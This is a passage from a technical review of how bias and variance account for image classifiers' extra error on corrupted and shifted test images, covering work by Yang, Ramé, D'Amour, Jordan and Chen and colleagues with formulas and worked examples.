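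They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C results, but those results are mixed. ResNet-50 has a clearly lower mCE than ResNet-18 but a slightly higher relative mCE, which compares increases in error. The two networks also use different blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. In the later ResNeXt family, the larger network had the lower relative mCE. Depth may therefore reduce the gap in some designs but not in others.

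### Could the result be sampling noise?

Yang and colleagues used only six networks per width, but when they repeated their estimates on two separate parts of the data, the results differed by about 0.6 percent for bias and 3 percent for variance, averaged over widths.

Differences of this size are far too small to matter here. For example, with a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.12, both differences would be less than 0.005, while the squared bias and variance appear to have risen by at least several hundredths, and possibly by tenths.

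The check has two limits. It used ResNet18 instead of the main experiment's ResNet34, which probably makes little difference, and it used clean test images, while training runs may differ more on shifted ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that networks from repeated standard training runs have almost the same true error rate on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, but reports that variance between runs appears when the distribution shifts. This variance in overall error rates is different from the variance in the decomposition, because two networks can have identical error rates and still disagree on many images. It is still a reason to expect noisier estimates on CIFAR-10-C, but the noise would have to be many times larger than on clean images to overturn the result.

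This kind of check also can't detect errors that affect both parts of the data in the same way. If something about the training procedure inflates bias relative to variance, it will do so in both parts, and their results will still agree.

### One dataset, one family and one average

Yang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with other architectures (ResNeXt and VGG), other datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100), smaller training sets, weaker weight decay and cross-entropy loss. In every case, bias fell as width increased, while variance rose and then fell. These repetitions are good evidence for the paper's main finding, which is about width, but they all used ordinary test images. The corruption result comes from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. The paper's theoretical analysis doesn't cover corrupted images, because its test inputs come from the same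 distribution as its training inputs.

The curves also average over the benchmark's 15 corruptions, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose that on ten corruptions squared bias rises by 0.30 and variance by 0.05, while on the other five squared bias rises by 0.05 and variance by 0.20. On average, squared bias then rises by about 0.22 and variance by 0.10. Bias accounts for over two thirds of the average gap, although variance accounts for most of the gap on a third of the corruptions.

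These numbers are invented, but corruptions do differ in how they affect networks. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots the accuracy of many networks on corrupted images against their accuracy on clean ones. The points lie close to a straight line for some corruptions, so that clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy well, but are much more scattered for others. Many corruptions also follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and the paper doesn't explain why. These plots don't measure bias or variance, but they show that the same kind of corruption can affect networks differently on the two benchmarks. This makes it harder to assume that Yang and colleagues' result would carry over to ImageNet-C.

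Averaging over severities raises a similar problem, because errors on images too damaged for any network to recognise also count as bias. If most of the increase in bias came from such images, the result would partly reflect the benchmark, not just the networks. Separate results for mild corruptions, where the object is still easy to recognise, would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give them.

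### Squared error and accuracy

In the abstract, Yang and colleagues write that "most of the drop in accuracy comes from increased bias". But they split squared error into bias and variance on CIFAR-10-C, and the change in squared error doesn't determine the change in accuracy. Take an image with two possible classes, and suppose every network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean version and 0.6 on the corrupted version. The squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.32, all of it squared bias, but every network still classifies the image correctly. If the probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the squared error rises by only 0.04, but every network goes from right to wrong.

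Much of the increase in squared bias could therefore come from images that the networks still classify correctly, but with less confidence. Most of the lost accuracy might then come from other images, where the split between bias and variance could be different. Yang and colleagues decomposed the error rate itself, but only for clean images.

Squared error and error rate probably give similar results in this case. In the depth comparison on CIFAR-10-C, the networks with lower squared bias also had lower error rates, despite their higher variance. This supports the view that bias affects accuracy too, but it does not establish what fraction of the lost accuracy is due to bias. The claim in the body of the paper is more careful because it is only about the gap in squared error.

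### Later work on corrupted images

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on ImageNet-C or with pretrained vision transformers. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same group, is instead about why training on adversarial examples raises the error on clean images.

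The closest work on larger images is by Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They derive a decomposition into noise, bias and variance for a whole class of losses that includes both squared error and cross-entropy. In place of the ordinary variance they use a quantity called Bregman information. For a convex function $\phi$ and a random prediction $X$, it is

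$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)] - \phi(\mathbb{E}[X]),$$

which is the ordinary variance if $\phi(x) = x^2$.

Gruber and Buettner computed this term on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but to find out which predictions to distrust. In one test, they rejected uncertain predictions until accuracy on severely corrupted images matched accuracy on the validation set. A threshold strict enough to do this also rejected about 14 percent of ordinary images when they measured uncertainty by the network's confidence, but only about 7 percent when they used the variance term.

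Variance therefore tends to be high on the corrupted images that networks get wrong. This is compatible with the bias view, because variance can identify the difficult images very well and still be the smaller part of the error on each of them. If squared bias is 0.05 and variance 0.01 on easy images, and 0.80 and 0.20 on difficult ones, variance separates the two groups very well even though bias accounts for about four fifths of the difference in error.

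*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compares many methods of estimating uncertainty. It reports how well each method's ranking of images matches the ranking by the bias term, on clean ImageNet images and on perturbed ones at severities 1 and 2. The estimates track bias to some extent. But a rank correlation would stay the same if the bias on every image doubled, so it can't show how much of the corruption gap is bias.

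A replication with ResNets on ImageNet-C would be fairly simple, since it needs only six training runs per width on halves of ImageNet. Pretrained transformers are harder, because their training randomness includes the pretraining. If someone fine-tunes one pretrained model six times on different data, all six networks inherit its peculiarities. The resulting errors would count as bias in the estimate, even if separately pretrained models would have disagreed about the same images. Measuring the full variance would require repeating the pretraining too, which for the largest models is too expensive for most research groups.

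## The view that shifted inputs mainly raise variance

Training images constrain a network's output most strongly on images that resemble them. On an unfamiliar image, many outputs are compatible with a perfect fit to the training data, so separately trained networks may well disagree. If they do so under noise or fog, the extra error should be mostly variance. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) give the most developed version of this argument in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They studied the benefit of averaging several networks when the test images come from a new source, and corrupted images are a natural further case.

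### Averaging weights instead of outputs

An ensemble of $M$ networks processes every image $M$ times. Ramé and colleagues avoid this repetition by averaging the networks' weights instead of their outputs. They fine-tune many networks from one pretrained starting point, varying the data order and settings such as the learning rate, and then average each weight across the networks. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of the fine-tuned networks.

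Their formula for the expected squared error of this network on a new domain (a new source of images, such as drawings for a network trained on photographs) is

$$\text{risk} = B + \frac{V}{M} + \left(1 - \frac1M\right)C + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The first three terms are the same as for an ensemble of correlated networks: the squared bias $B$, the variance $V$ of a single network and the covariance $C$ between two members.

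The last term, locality, is new. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average weights and the member furthest from them. The term is necessary because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging weights only approximates averaging outputs. If the members lie close together, the output changes almost linearly between them. Their deviations from the average weights sum to zero, so the linear changes cancel and only a second-order error remains.

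Networks must differ for their covariance to be low, but locality requires their weights to be similar. Ramé and colleagues showed this conflict on OfficeHome, a collection of object pictures in four styles. They averaged 20 networks and tested them on the "Art" style, which none had seen in fine-tuning. When all the networks started from the same classifier weights, averaging their weights gave 67.3 percent accuracy and an ordinary ensemble gave 66.1 percent. When the classifier's starting weights differed, the ensemble improved to 67.5 percent but the weight average fell to 65.0 percent. With very different training settings, the weight average fell to 56.6 percent.

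### Bias on a new domain

The formula holds for any values of $B$ and $V$, so it is consistent with both explanations of the corruption gap. The argument for the variance explanation comes from two further results about how each term changes on a new domain.

The first, Proposition 2, concerns bias. Let $y_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $y_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the correct outputs for image $x$ in the training domain and the new domain, and let $p_{\text{new}}$ be the distribution of images in the new domain. The support of the training distribution is the set of images to which it gives a probability above zero. Then

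$$B = \underbrace{\int_{\text{inside support}} (y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{train}})^2\, p_{\text{new}}\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}} + \underbrace{\int_{\text{outside support}} (y_{\text{new}} - \bar f)^2\, p_{\text{new}}\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}} + O(\epsilon).$$

Correlation shift is the error caused by the same image now having a different label. Support mismatch is the averaged predictor's error on images that could not have occurred in training.

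The proof splits the new images into those inside the training support and those outside it. Inside the support, the error of the averaged predictor $\bar f$ equals the change in the correct answer plus the error it would have made in the training domain. Ramé and colleagues assume that this training-domain error is at most a small number $\epsilon$ on every image in the support, so only the change in the correct answer matters. They consider this reasonable for a large network with plenty of representative training data. They also assume noiseless labels and a bounded change in the correct answers. The simplification doesn't apply outside the support, because fitting the training data does not directly limit $\bar f$ there.

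### Variance far from the training images

Proposition 3 concerns variance and requires stronger assumptions. The network must be in the kernel regime, an idealisation of very wide networks in which training barely changes the internal features. A fixed function $K(x,x')$, the neural tangent kernel, then determines how much a training step on one image changes the output on another. One can read it as a measure of similarity between the two images for that network.

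In this regime, Ramé and colleagues treat the trained network as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose variance has an exact formula. They also assume that every training image has the same similarity to itself, $K(x_i,x_i)=\lambda$ (this is the "equal norm" assumption), and that the similarity between any two different training images is close to zero. The variance on a test image then simplifies to

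$$V(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ training images. Each similar training image removes some of the variance.

Suppose that $\lambda$ and $K(x,x)$ are both 1, and that a clean photograph has similarity 0.8 to one training image and 0 to the rest. Its variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If noise reduces the similarity to 0.3, the variance rises to $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, because the training data constrain the output much less.

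Averaging over the test images gives the proposition itself:

$$\bar V = \frac{n}{2\lambda}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 + \lambda_{\text{new}} - \frac{n}{2\lambda}\,\beta_{\text{new}} + O(\epsilon).$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the similarity between different training images. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of images. Its square, with similarity measured by $K^2$, is the average similarity within the first collection plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. The other two quantities depend only on the test images. $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is the average similarity of a test image to itself, and $\beta_{\text{new}}$ is the average of $K^2$ between different test images. For a given test set, variance therefore grows with the distance between the training images and the test images.

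The corruption gap, however, compares two test sets for one training set, so $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ and $\beta_{\text{new}}$ can change too. If the kernel scales in proportion to the contrast of each image, halving the contrast of the clean photograph reduces $K(x,x)$ to 0.25 and the similarity to the training image to 0.4. The variance is then $0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$, a quarter of its value on the clean photograph. Rescaling the test images to the same norm as the training images would rule this case out, but without rescaling, the proposition does not guarantee that a corruption raises variance.

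The assumption of low similarity causes a more serious problem. If the training images barely resemble one another, a new clean photograph from the same source will usually barely resemble them either. Taken literally, the assumption therefore implies that the variance on clean images is already close to its maximum, $K(x,x)$, so a corruption can hardly raise it. Ramé and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, in which the images form groups with high similarity inside each group. They sketch an upper bound on the variance for that case and leave the full proof to later work, but an upper bound would not show that variance has to grow with distance.

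It is also unclear which variance the formula describes. Ramé and colleagues hold the training images and the initial weights fixed, whereas the variance that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C includes the effects of varying both. In the idealised kernel regime with squared loss, the result of running gradient descent to convergence depends only on the data and the initial weights, so runs with both fixed would hardly differ. The formula makes more sense as the spread among all the functions that fit the training data, which is still a reasonable guide to how loosely the data constrain predictions on a distant image.

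### Corruptions and the training support

Corruption is covariate shift, which Ramé and colleagues call diversity shift, so the correlation-shift term is zero. They conclude that variance dominates under diversity shift, which would make corrupted images a clear case for averaging.

The two propositions do not establish that conclusion, because one lists the sources of bias and the other gives conditions under which variance grows, but neither compares the sizes of the two terms. Support mismatch can be large even when every label stays the same. For example, if the training set contains only clean photographs and the test images are heavily pixelated, the averaged predictor's error on the test images counts as bias. Yang and colleagues' finding that squared bias rises sharply on CIFAR-10-C is therefore compatible with Proposition 2.

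The theory leaves room for a large increase in bias whether or not the training support includes corrupted images. Real photographs always contain some noise and blur, so a corrupted image is arguably just improbable in training, not impossible, and there would then be no support mismatch. But the proof also assumes that the averaged predictor is almost exactly right on every image in the support, however improbable. If the support includes severely corrupted images, this assumption is not believable, because the network has rarely or never seen one. Proposition 4, a more general version of the result, drops the assumption and includes a separate term for ordinary bias, weighted by how often each image occurs in the new domain.

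Ramé and colleagues cite an earlier argument that support mismatch is irreducible, because an image outside the support could in principle have any label. This is too pessimistic for common corruptions, where the label is known to stay the same. A network can learn to ignore noise if its training includes suitable distortions. Ramé and colleagues also suggest reducing the mismatch by pretraining, which might map images from both domains to similar internal features even if their pixels differ.

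### DomainBed and ColoredMNIST

In the experiments behind this theory, Ramé and colleagues tested their method on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections, rather than on common corruptions. Each collection contains several domains, and they trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out. Ye and colleagues had earlier found that diversity shift dominates in all five collections.

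With a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, the best single network from each search over settings averaged 65.6 percent accuracy. Averaging the weights of 60 networks raised this to 68.0 percent, while an ensemble of 20 networks reached 67.2 percent. The gain from weight averaging was 3.4 points on both OfficeHome and DomainNet, a larger collection that includes sketches and paintings, but only 0.5 points on VLCS.

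These gains support the claim that variance contributes to error on new domains. They are weak evidence that variance dominates, since the error rate fell only from 34.4 to 32.0 percent, a relative drop of about 7 percent. If the networks were independent and error were measured as squared error, averaging 60 of them would remove 98 percent of the variance. The networks shared their pretraining and much of their training data, so some of the remaining error may be covariance between them. Accuracy may also respond to averaging differently than squared error does. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that variance makes up most of the error and averaging removes it.

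Averaging weights might also help for a reason unrelated to variance. Cha and colleagues argued that it finds flat regions of the training loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Ramé and colleagues object that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flatness directly, averaged 64.5 percent accuracy on DomainBed, against 66.9 percent for Cha and colleagues' weight averaging. Combining the two methods gave 65.5 percent. Flatness alone evidently does not explain the gain, so it is more plausible that lower variance contributes.

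ColoredMNIST is the opposite case. Its handwritten digits have colours that predict the label, but the strength of that relation differs between domains, and in one domain it is reversed. Single networks trained on the other domains got 10.3 percent right on the reversed one, roughly what they would score by relying on colour alone, and averaging 60 sets of weights also gave 10.3 percent. Across the three domains, averaging lowered accuracy slightly, from 51.7 to 50.6 percent. When Ramé and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on the test domain, Fishr, a method that penalises differences between the training domains, reached 58.9 percent on the reversed domain, while the weight average still got 10.3 percent. These results fit the prediction that averaging does not correct for correlation shift, but they do not show how much of the error is bias when only the inputs change.

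### Repeated training runs on ImageNet-C

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) present evidence from actual corruptions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with structural failures, in which every network learns the same misleading cue. This distinction is close to the one between variance and bias.

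They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single checkpoint that Google pretrained on about 300 million images. These copies differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the initial weights were drawn. The table gives the mean accuracy for four corruptions at severity 5, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. All figures are percentages.

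| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

Networks that perform about equally well on clean images can therefore differ by several points under pixelation. Pretraining on far more data did not remove the effect, and under reduced contrast the spread was larger for BiT than for ResNet-50.

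Even equally good networks would vary somewhat in measured accuracy, because a test set is finite. If their errors on the 50,000 validation images were independent, the standard deviation in accuracy could not exceed about 0.2 points. The spread under brightness changes is close to that limit, but the spread under pixelation is more than ten times as large and must come from real differences between the networks.

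Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would do well on corrupted images. The correlations were weak, and every 95 percent confidence interval included zero. With only 50 and 30 networks, those intervals are wide, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The clean accuracies were also so similar that there was little real variation to correlate with.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of instability in a medical setting. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, and the networks' scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

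### Equal accuracy on different images

Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* separates real differences in accuracy from the noise of a finite test set. It subtracts the spread that independent errors would produce from the spread observed between runs. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 percentage points on the validation set, but the estimated spread on the underlying distribution of clean images was only 0.034 points.

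The estimate was higher on shifted test sets: 0.179 points on ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual positions and settings), 0.181 on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. It was 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, which its creators collected to match the original distribution. None of these sets contains ImageNet-C's corruptions, but the pattern agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' results.

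Jordan links the pattern to an analysis of logistic regression by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024). In their model, runs without pretraining differ more on test inputs outside the training support, because predictions on those inputs depend more on the initial weights. Such inputs can therefore raise variance as well as bias.

Such a spread in accuracy can be very different from the variance in the decomposition. Suppose two networks classify ten images and put all their confidence in one class each time. The first is wrong only on images 1 and 2, and the second only on images 3 and 4. Both are 80 percent accurate, so their accuracies have no spread. But they disagree on four images, and the two-network estimate gives a risk of 0.40, all of it variance. If both had instead made the same wrong predictions on images 1 and 2 and been right on the rest, their accuracies would be unchanged,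 but the whole risk of 0.40 would be squared bias.

A lemma in Jordan's study makes the relation exact. Let $e_i$ be 1 if a network is wrong on image $i$ and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_T(\text{error rate}) = \text{average over pairs } (i,j) \text{ of } \mathrm{Cov}_T(e_i, e_j).$$

Accuracy varies between runs when errors on different images tend to occur together, so that a network that misclassifies one pixelated photograph is more likely to misclassify others. Prediction variance instead measures how much the networks' outputs vary on the same image. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 percent of the test images. Changing a single initial weight by 0.1 percent produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14 percent.

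The spread in accuracy sets a lower limit on how much the errors vary on individual images, but the limit is very weak. Under pixelation, the standard deviation of 2.4 points implies that the variance of $e_i$, averaged over images, is at least $0.024^2$, or about 0.0006. With a mean accuracy of 19.7 percent, it could be as high as $0.197 \times 0.803$, or about 0.16. The published accuracies are compatible with any value in between, so the fall from 75.9 percent on clean images does not establish bias.

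Disagreement between networks is more informative. D'Amour and colleagues report it for ObjectNet but not for ImageNet-C. Two ResNet-50s disagreed on 24.5 percent of ordinary ImageNet images from the classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9 percent of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, disagreement rose from 9.4 to 25.3 percent. These increases are direct signs that predictions vary more on unfamiliar images. All the networks had the same training images, and the BiT networks also shared their pretraining, so the figures leave out some of the variance that Yang and colleagues' design would include.

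Shared mistakes were also common. Two ResNet-50s chose the same class on 49.1 percent of the ObjectNet images, but the average network was right on only 25.9 percent, so the two chose the same wrong class on at least 23 percent. The corresponding minimum for BiT is also about 23 percent. Comparable figures for ImageNet-C would be much more informative about the corruption gap than the spread in accuracy is.

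### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers build on the variance view without testing it on corruptions. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) repeat the point that equally good networks can behave differently on new data, and examine how this affects comparisons of medical imaging methods. They took run-to-run spreads from earlier studies and simulated comparisons with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A difference of about one point between two methods was quite likely to be a false finding, however large the test set. The simulation assumes a spread in overall scores, so it cannot show whether prediction variance explains the error on unfamiliar images.

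In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) train networks with Ramé and colleagues' set-up but fine-tune each one on a different domain, as separate hospitals might. They argue that a plain average of the weights is then unreliable. The networks' weights point in different directions, most of all in the final classification layer, and the average of two weight vectors of equal length at an angle $\vartheta$ has only $\cos(\vartheta/2)$ times their length, which is half at 120 degrees. In Ramé and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of locality, and it can happen whether the networks' errors on the new images come mostly from bias or from variance. Ramé and colleagues' formula also assumes that all the networks come from the same distribution of training procedures, which no longer holds when each network has its own fixed domain.

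## The view that bias and variance rise together

Networks may also disagree on the images that mislead most of them, in which case corruption would raise bias and variance together. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence for such a link. It reports that squared bias and variance are approximately equal on each image that the networks classify correctly, a pattern it calls bias-variance alignment. All the test images were ordinary, and the paper mentions shifted data only as a possible extension, so whether the result applies to corrupted images depends on what causes the alignment.

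### Alignment on individual images

Chen and colleagues trained 20 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 100 copies of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, each with different initial weights and a different random resample of the training data. They used the copies' outputs to estimate squared bias and variance for each test image, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two quantities. The table gives the slope and the $R^2$, the share of the variation in log variance that the line accounts for.

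| Dataset | Network | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

The very tight fit is weaker evidence that variance equals squared bias than it looks, because the $R^2$ would still be 1 if variance were exactly half the squared bias on every image. The paper labels the horizontal variable inconsistently, as both log bias and log squared bias, and only log squared bias fits its claim. With that variable, a slope of 0.9 means that variance grows about eightfold when squared bias grows tenfold, so squared bias gradually becomes larger relative to variance on harder images. The logarithms also give great weight to images on which both terms are tiny and contribute almost nothing to the risk. On an ordinary scale, the points form a cone,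 with a wider range of variances as squared bias grows.

The pattern also appeared with EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet, and it changed little when all copies had the same training images. It was weak or absent in very small networks, and it did not appear when Chen and colleagues decomposed cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. In a revised version of the paper, *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (2024), they also found it in BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to sort questions into 47 classes.

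For misclassified images, squared bias is instead larger than variance. With two classes, if the averaged predictor gives the right class a probability $p$, the squared bias is $2(1-p)^2$ and the variance is at most $2p(1-p)$, so the squared bias is at least as large as the variance whenever $p$ is below one half.

Networks misclassify many more images when the images are corrupted. A ResNet-50 gets about 24 percent of clean ImageNet images wrong, but about 61 percent of the images in ImageNet-C. If the pattern carries over to corrupted images, an image that changes from right to wrong will usually add more bias than variance to the risk. The alignment result is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the extra risk on CIFAR-10-C is bias.

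### Calibration as an explanation

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the classes. For example, among all images to which it gives a 70 percent probability of "cat", 70 percent should be cats. Chen and colleagues prove that squared bias and variance are linked when the averaged predictor is calibrated.

Since the label $y$ is one-hot, $\|y\|^2 = 1$. Expanding the squares in the definitions of squared bias and variance gives

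$$B = 1 - 2\,y\cdot\bar f + \|\bar f\|^2, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_T\|f\|^2 - \|\bar f\|^2.$$

Subtract the second from the first and average over the test images:

$$B - V = \underbrace{\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\|f\|^2\right)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{2\left(\mathbb{E}\|\bar f\|^2 - \mathbb{E}[y\cdot\bar f]\right)}_{\text{overconfidence}}.$$

The uncertainty term depends only on how individual networks spread their probabilities. It is zero if every network assigns a probability of 1 to one class, and it reaches 0.90 if every network assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes.

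The overconfidence term compares two averages. $\mathbb{E}[y\cdot\bar f]$ is the mean probability that the averaged predictor gives the right class, and $\mathbb{E}\|\bar f\|^2$ is what that mean would be if the predictor were calibrated. To see why, take all the images to which $\bar f$ gives class $k$ a probability of $q$. Under calibration, a share $q$ of them belong to class $k$, so the average of $y_k \bar f_k$ over these images is $q^2$, which is also the value of $\bar f_k^2$. The term therefore vanishes for a calibrated predictor. It is positive when the predictor gives high probabilities to classes that turn out to be right too rarely, and negative when it is underconfident. (It can also vanish by accident if overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others.)

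A calibrated averaged predictor thus has at least as much squared bias as variance, because the uncertainty term is never negative. If the individual networks are also nearly certain of their answers, squared bias and variance are almost equal. If both conditions hold on clean and on corrupted images, bias and variance each account for about half of the corruption gap. Variance could make up most of the risk on corrupted images only if the averaged predictor were underconfident there.

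A hypothetical example with two classes shows how overconfidence can raise bias without raising variance. Suppose each network puts all its confidence in one class, and on every image 80 percent of the networks choose the same class. The variance is 0.32 on every image. The squared bias is 0.08 where the majority is right and 1.28 where it is wrong. If the majority is right on 80 percent of clean images, the averaged predictor is calibrated and the mean squared bias is $0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 1.28 = 0.32$, the same as the variance. Now suppose the networks split in the same proportions on corrupted images, but the majority is right on only 60 percent of them. The variance is still 0.32, but the mean squared bias rises to 0.56, so all of the extra risk is bias caused by overconfidence.

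This case also shows a weakness in the calibration explanation. Squared bias equals variance on average over the clean images, but not on any single image. On the images that the majority gets right, squared bias is only a quarter of the variance. Calibration can therefore explain why the two terms match on average over a whole test set, but not why they match on individual, correctly classified images, which is what Chen and colleagues set out to explain.

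Bias can also grow without any increase in overconfidence. In the earlier two-class example, every network still predicts the right class, but its probability for that class falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The uncertainty term rises from 0.18 to 0.48, while the overconfidence term is $-0.16$ on both versions.

Either process could explain the extra bias that Yang and colleagues measured, and their published curves do not distinguish between the two. Hesitation very likely contributes, since networks typically give their top class a lower probability on unfamiliar data. Anyone who still has the networks' outputs could tell the two processes apart by computing the average of $\|f\|^2$ on clean and corrupted images.

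Chen and colleagues tested their theorem on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-8 networks of four reduced widths. The theorem limits the difference between $B - V$ and the uncertainty term to at most twice the calibration error. The measured differences were between 0.63 and 0.76, and the limits were between 0.70 and 0.90. Because the inequality is mathematically proven, it would have held even for badly calibrated networks. A well-calibrated ensemble would have shown a difference close to zero. Chen and colleagues do not claim alignment for networks this small, so the test provides little evidence about calibration in the large ones.

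### Neural collapse as an explanation

Chen and colleagues' other explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features in a network's last layer become nearly identical for all training images of the same class, and the average features of each class move as far apart as possible in a symmetrical arrangement.

Neural collapse concerns training images only. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the features of a test image equal the ideal features of its class plus random noise, which differs from network to network. A number $s$ sets how far the ideal features lie from the centre of the arrangement. For two classes, with $c = e^{2s}$, the squared bias and variance of the probability given to each class are

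$$B_k = \frac{(c\log c - c + 1)^2}{(c-1)^4}, \qquad V_k = \frac{c\left((c-1)^2 - c\log^2 c\right)}{(c-1)^4}.$$

Summing these formulas over both classes gives the following calculated values.

| $s$ | Squared bias | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.146 | 1.57 |

Both terms rise as the classes move closer together, which fits the general idea of alignment. The ratio of squared bias to variance climbs from near zero for well-separated classes towards 3 as the separation disappears. If corruption acts by reducing $s$, bias should therefore grow faster than variance under the model. Reducing $s$ from 2 to 0.5 raises squared bias by 0.22 and variance by 0.12, so about 65 percent of the extra risk is bias. Chen and colleagues do not apply the model to corrupted images, and a real corruption might change the noise as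 well as the separation.

They also simulated the model, drawing predictions from ten imaginary networks for each of 200 images, and saw a clear alignment. Within each simulation, $s$ was the same for all images, so the true squared bias and true variance were too. The alignment must therefore come from estimating both quantities with only ten networks. If one network is far off on an image, the estimates of bias and variance for that image both go up. The same effect could produce some of the alignment on easy real images, where nearly all networks are almost certain of the right class and a single exception dominates both estimates. Estimating the two terms from separate sets of networks would remove this effect.

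### Error and disagreement between class predictions

Many studies record only which class each network predicts. This is enough for a decomposition if one treats each prediction as a one-hot vector, with all the confidence in the predicted class. The squared distance to the label is then 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is twice the error rate. Half the squared distance between two networks is 1 if they predict different classes and 0 if they agree, so the variance is the disagreement, the share of images on which two independently trained networks differ. With error rate $e$ and disagreement $d$,

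$$\text{risk} = 2e, \qquad V = d, \qquad B = 2e - d.$$

One-hot vectors contain no uncertainty, so the difference $B - V = 2(e - d)$ consists entirely of overconfidence, meaning that the networks agree with one another more often than they are right.

The following figures are invented.

| Images | Error rate | Disagreement | Risk | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
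| Corrupted | 30% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Increase | 25 points | 19 points | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Bias accounts for 62 percent of the increase in risk and variance for 38 percent. In general, the share due to variance is the rise in disagreement divided by twice the rise in the error rate, so variance accounts for most of the increase only when disagreement rises by more than the error rate does.

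### Disagreement on clean images

Disagreement can range from zero, if both networks make identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never fail on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that it is close to the error rate for networks trained on separate data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even for networks that share their training images and differ only in their random seeds. They tested several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house number photographs.

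They published both rates for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over 100 networks in each condition. The last two columns are calculated from their figures with the formulas above.

| What differs between networks | Error rate | Disagreement | Squared bias (calculated) | Variance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.324 | 0.348 |
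| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.367 | 0.307 |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.368 | 0.302 |

Bias and variance each make up about half of the risk in all four rows. Networks trained on the same images make some of the same mistakes because of those images, which moves about 0.04 from variance to bias.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between error and disagreement to calibration, and prove that the two rates are equal on any data for which the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble in their proof averages the networks' one-hot predictions. Its calibration error was about 0.04 when the networks had different training images and about 0.10 when they had the same ones, which is consistent with the larger mismatch in the lower rows. The equality does not hold for individual images. As Nakkiran and Bansal had observed,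 disagreement is higher than error on many images and lower on many others, and the differences roughly cancel.

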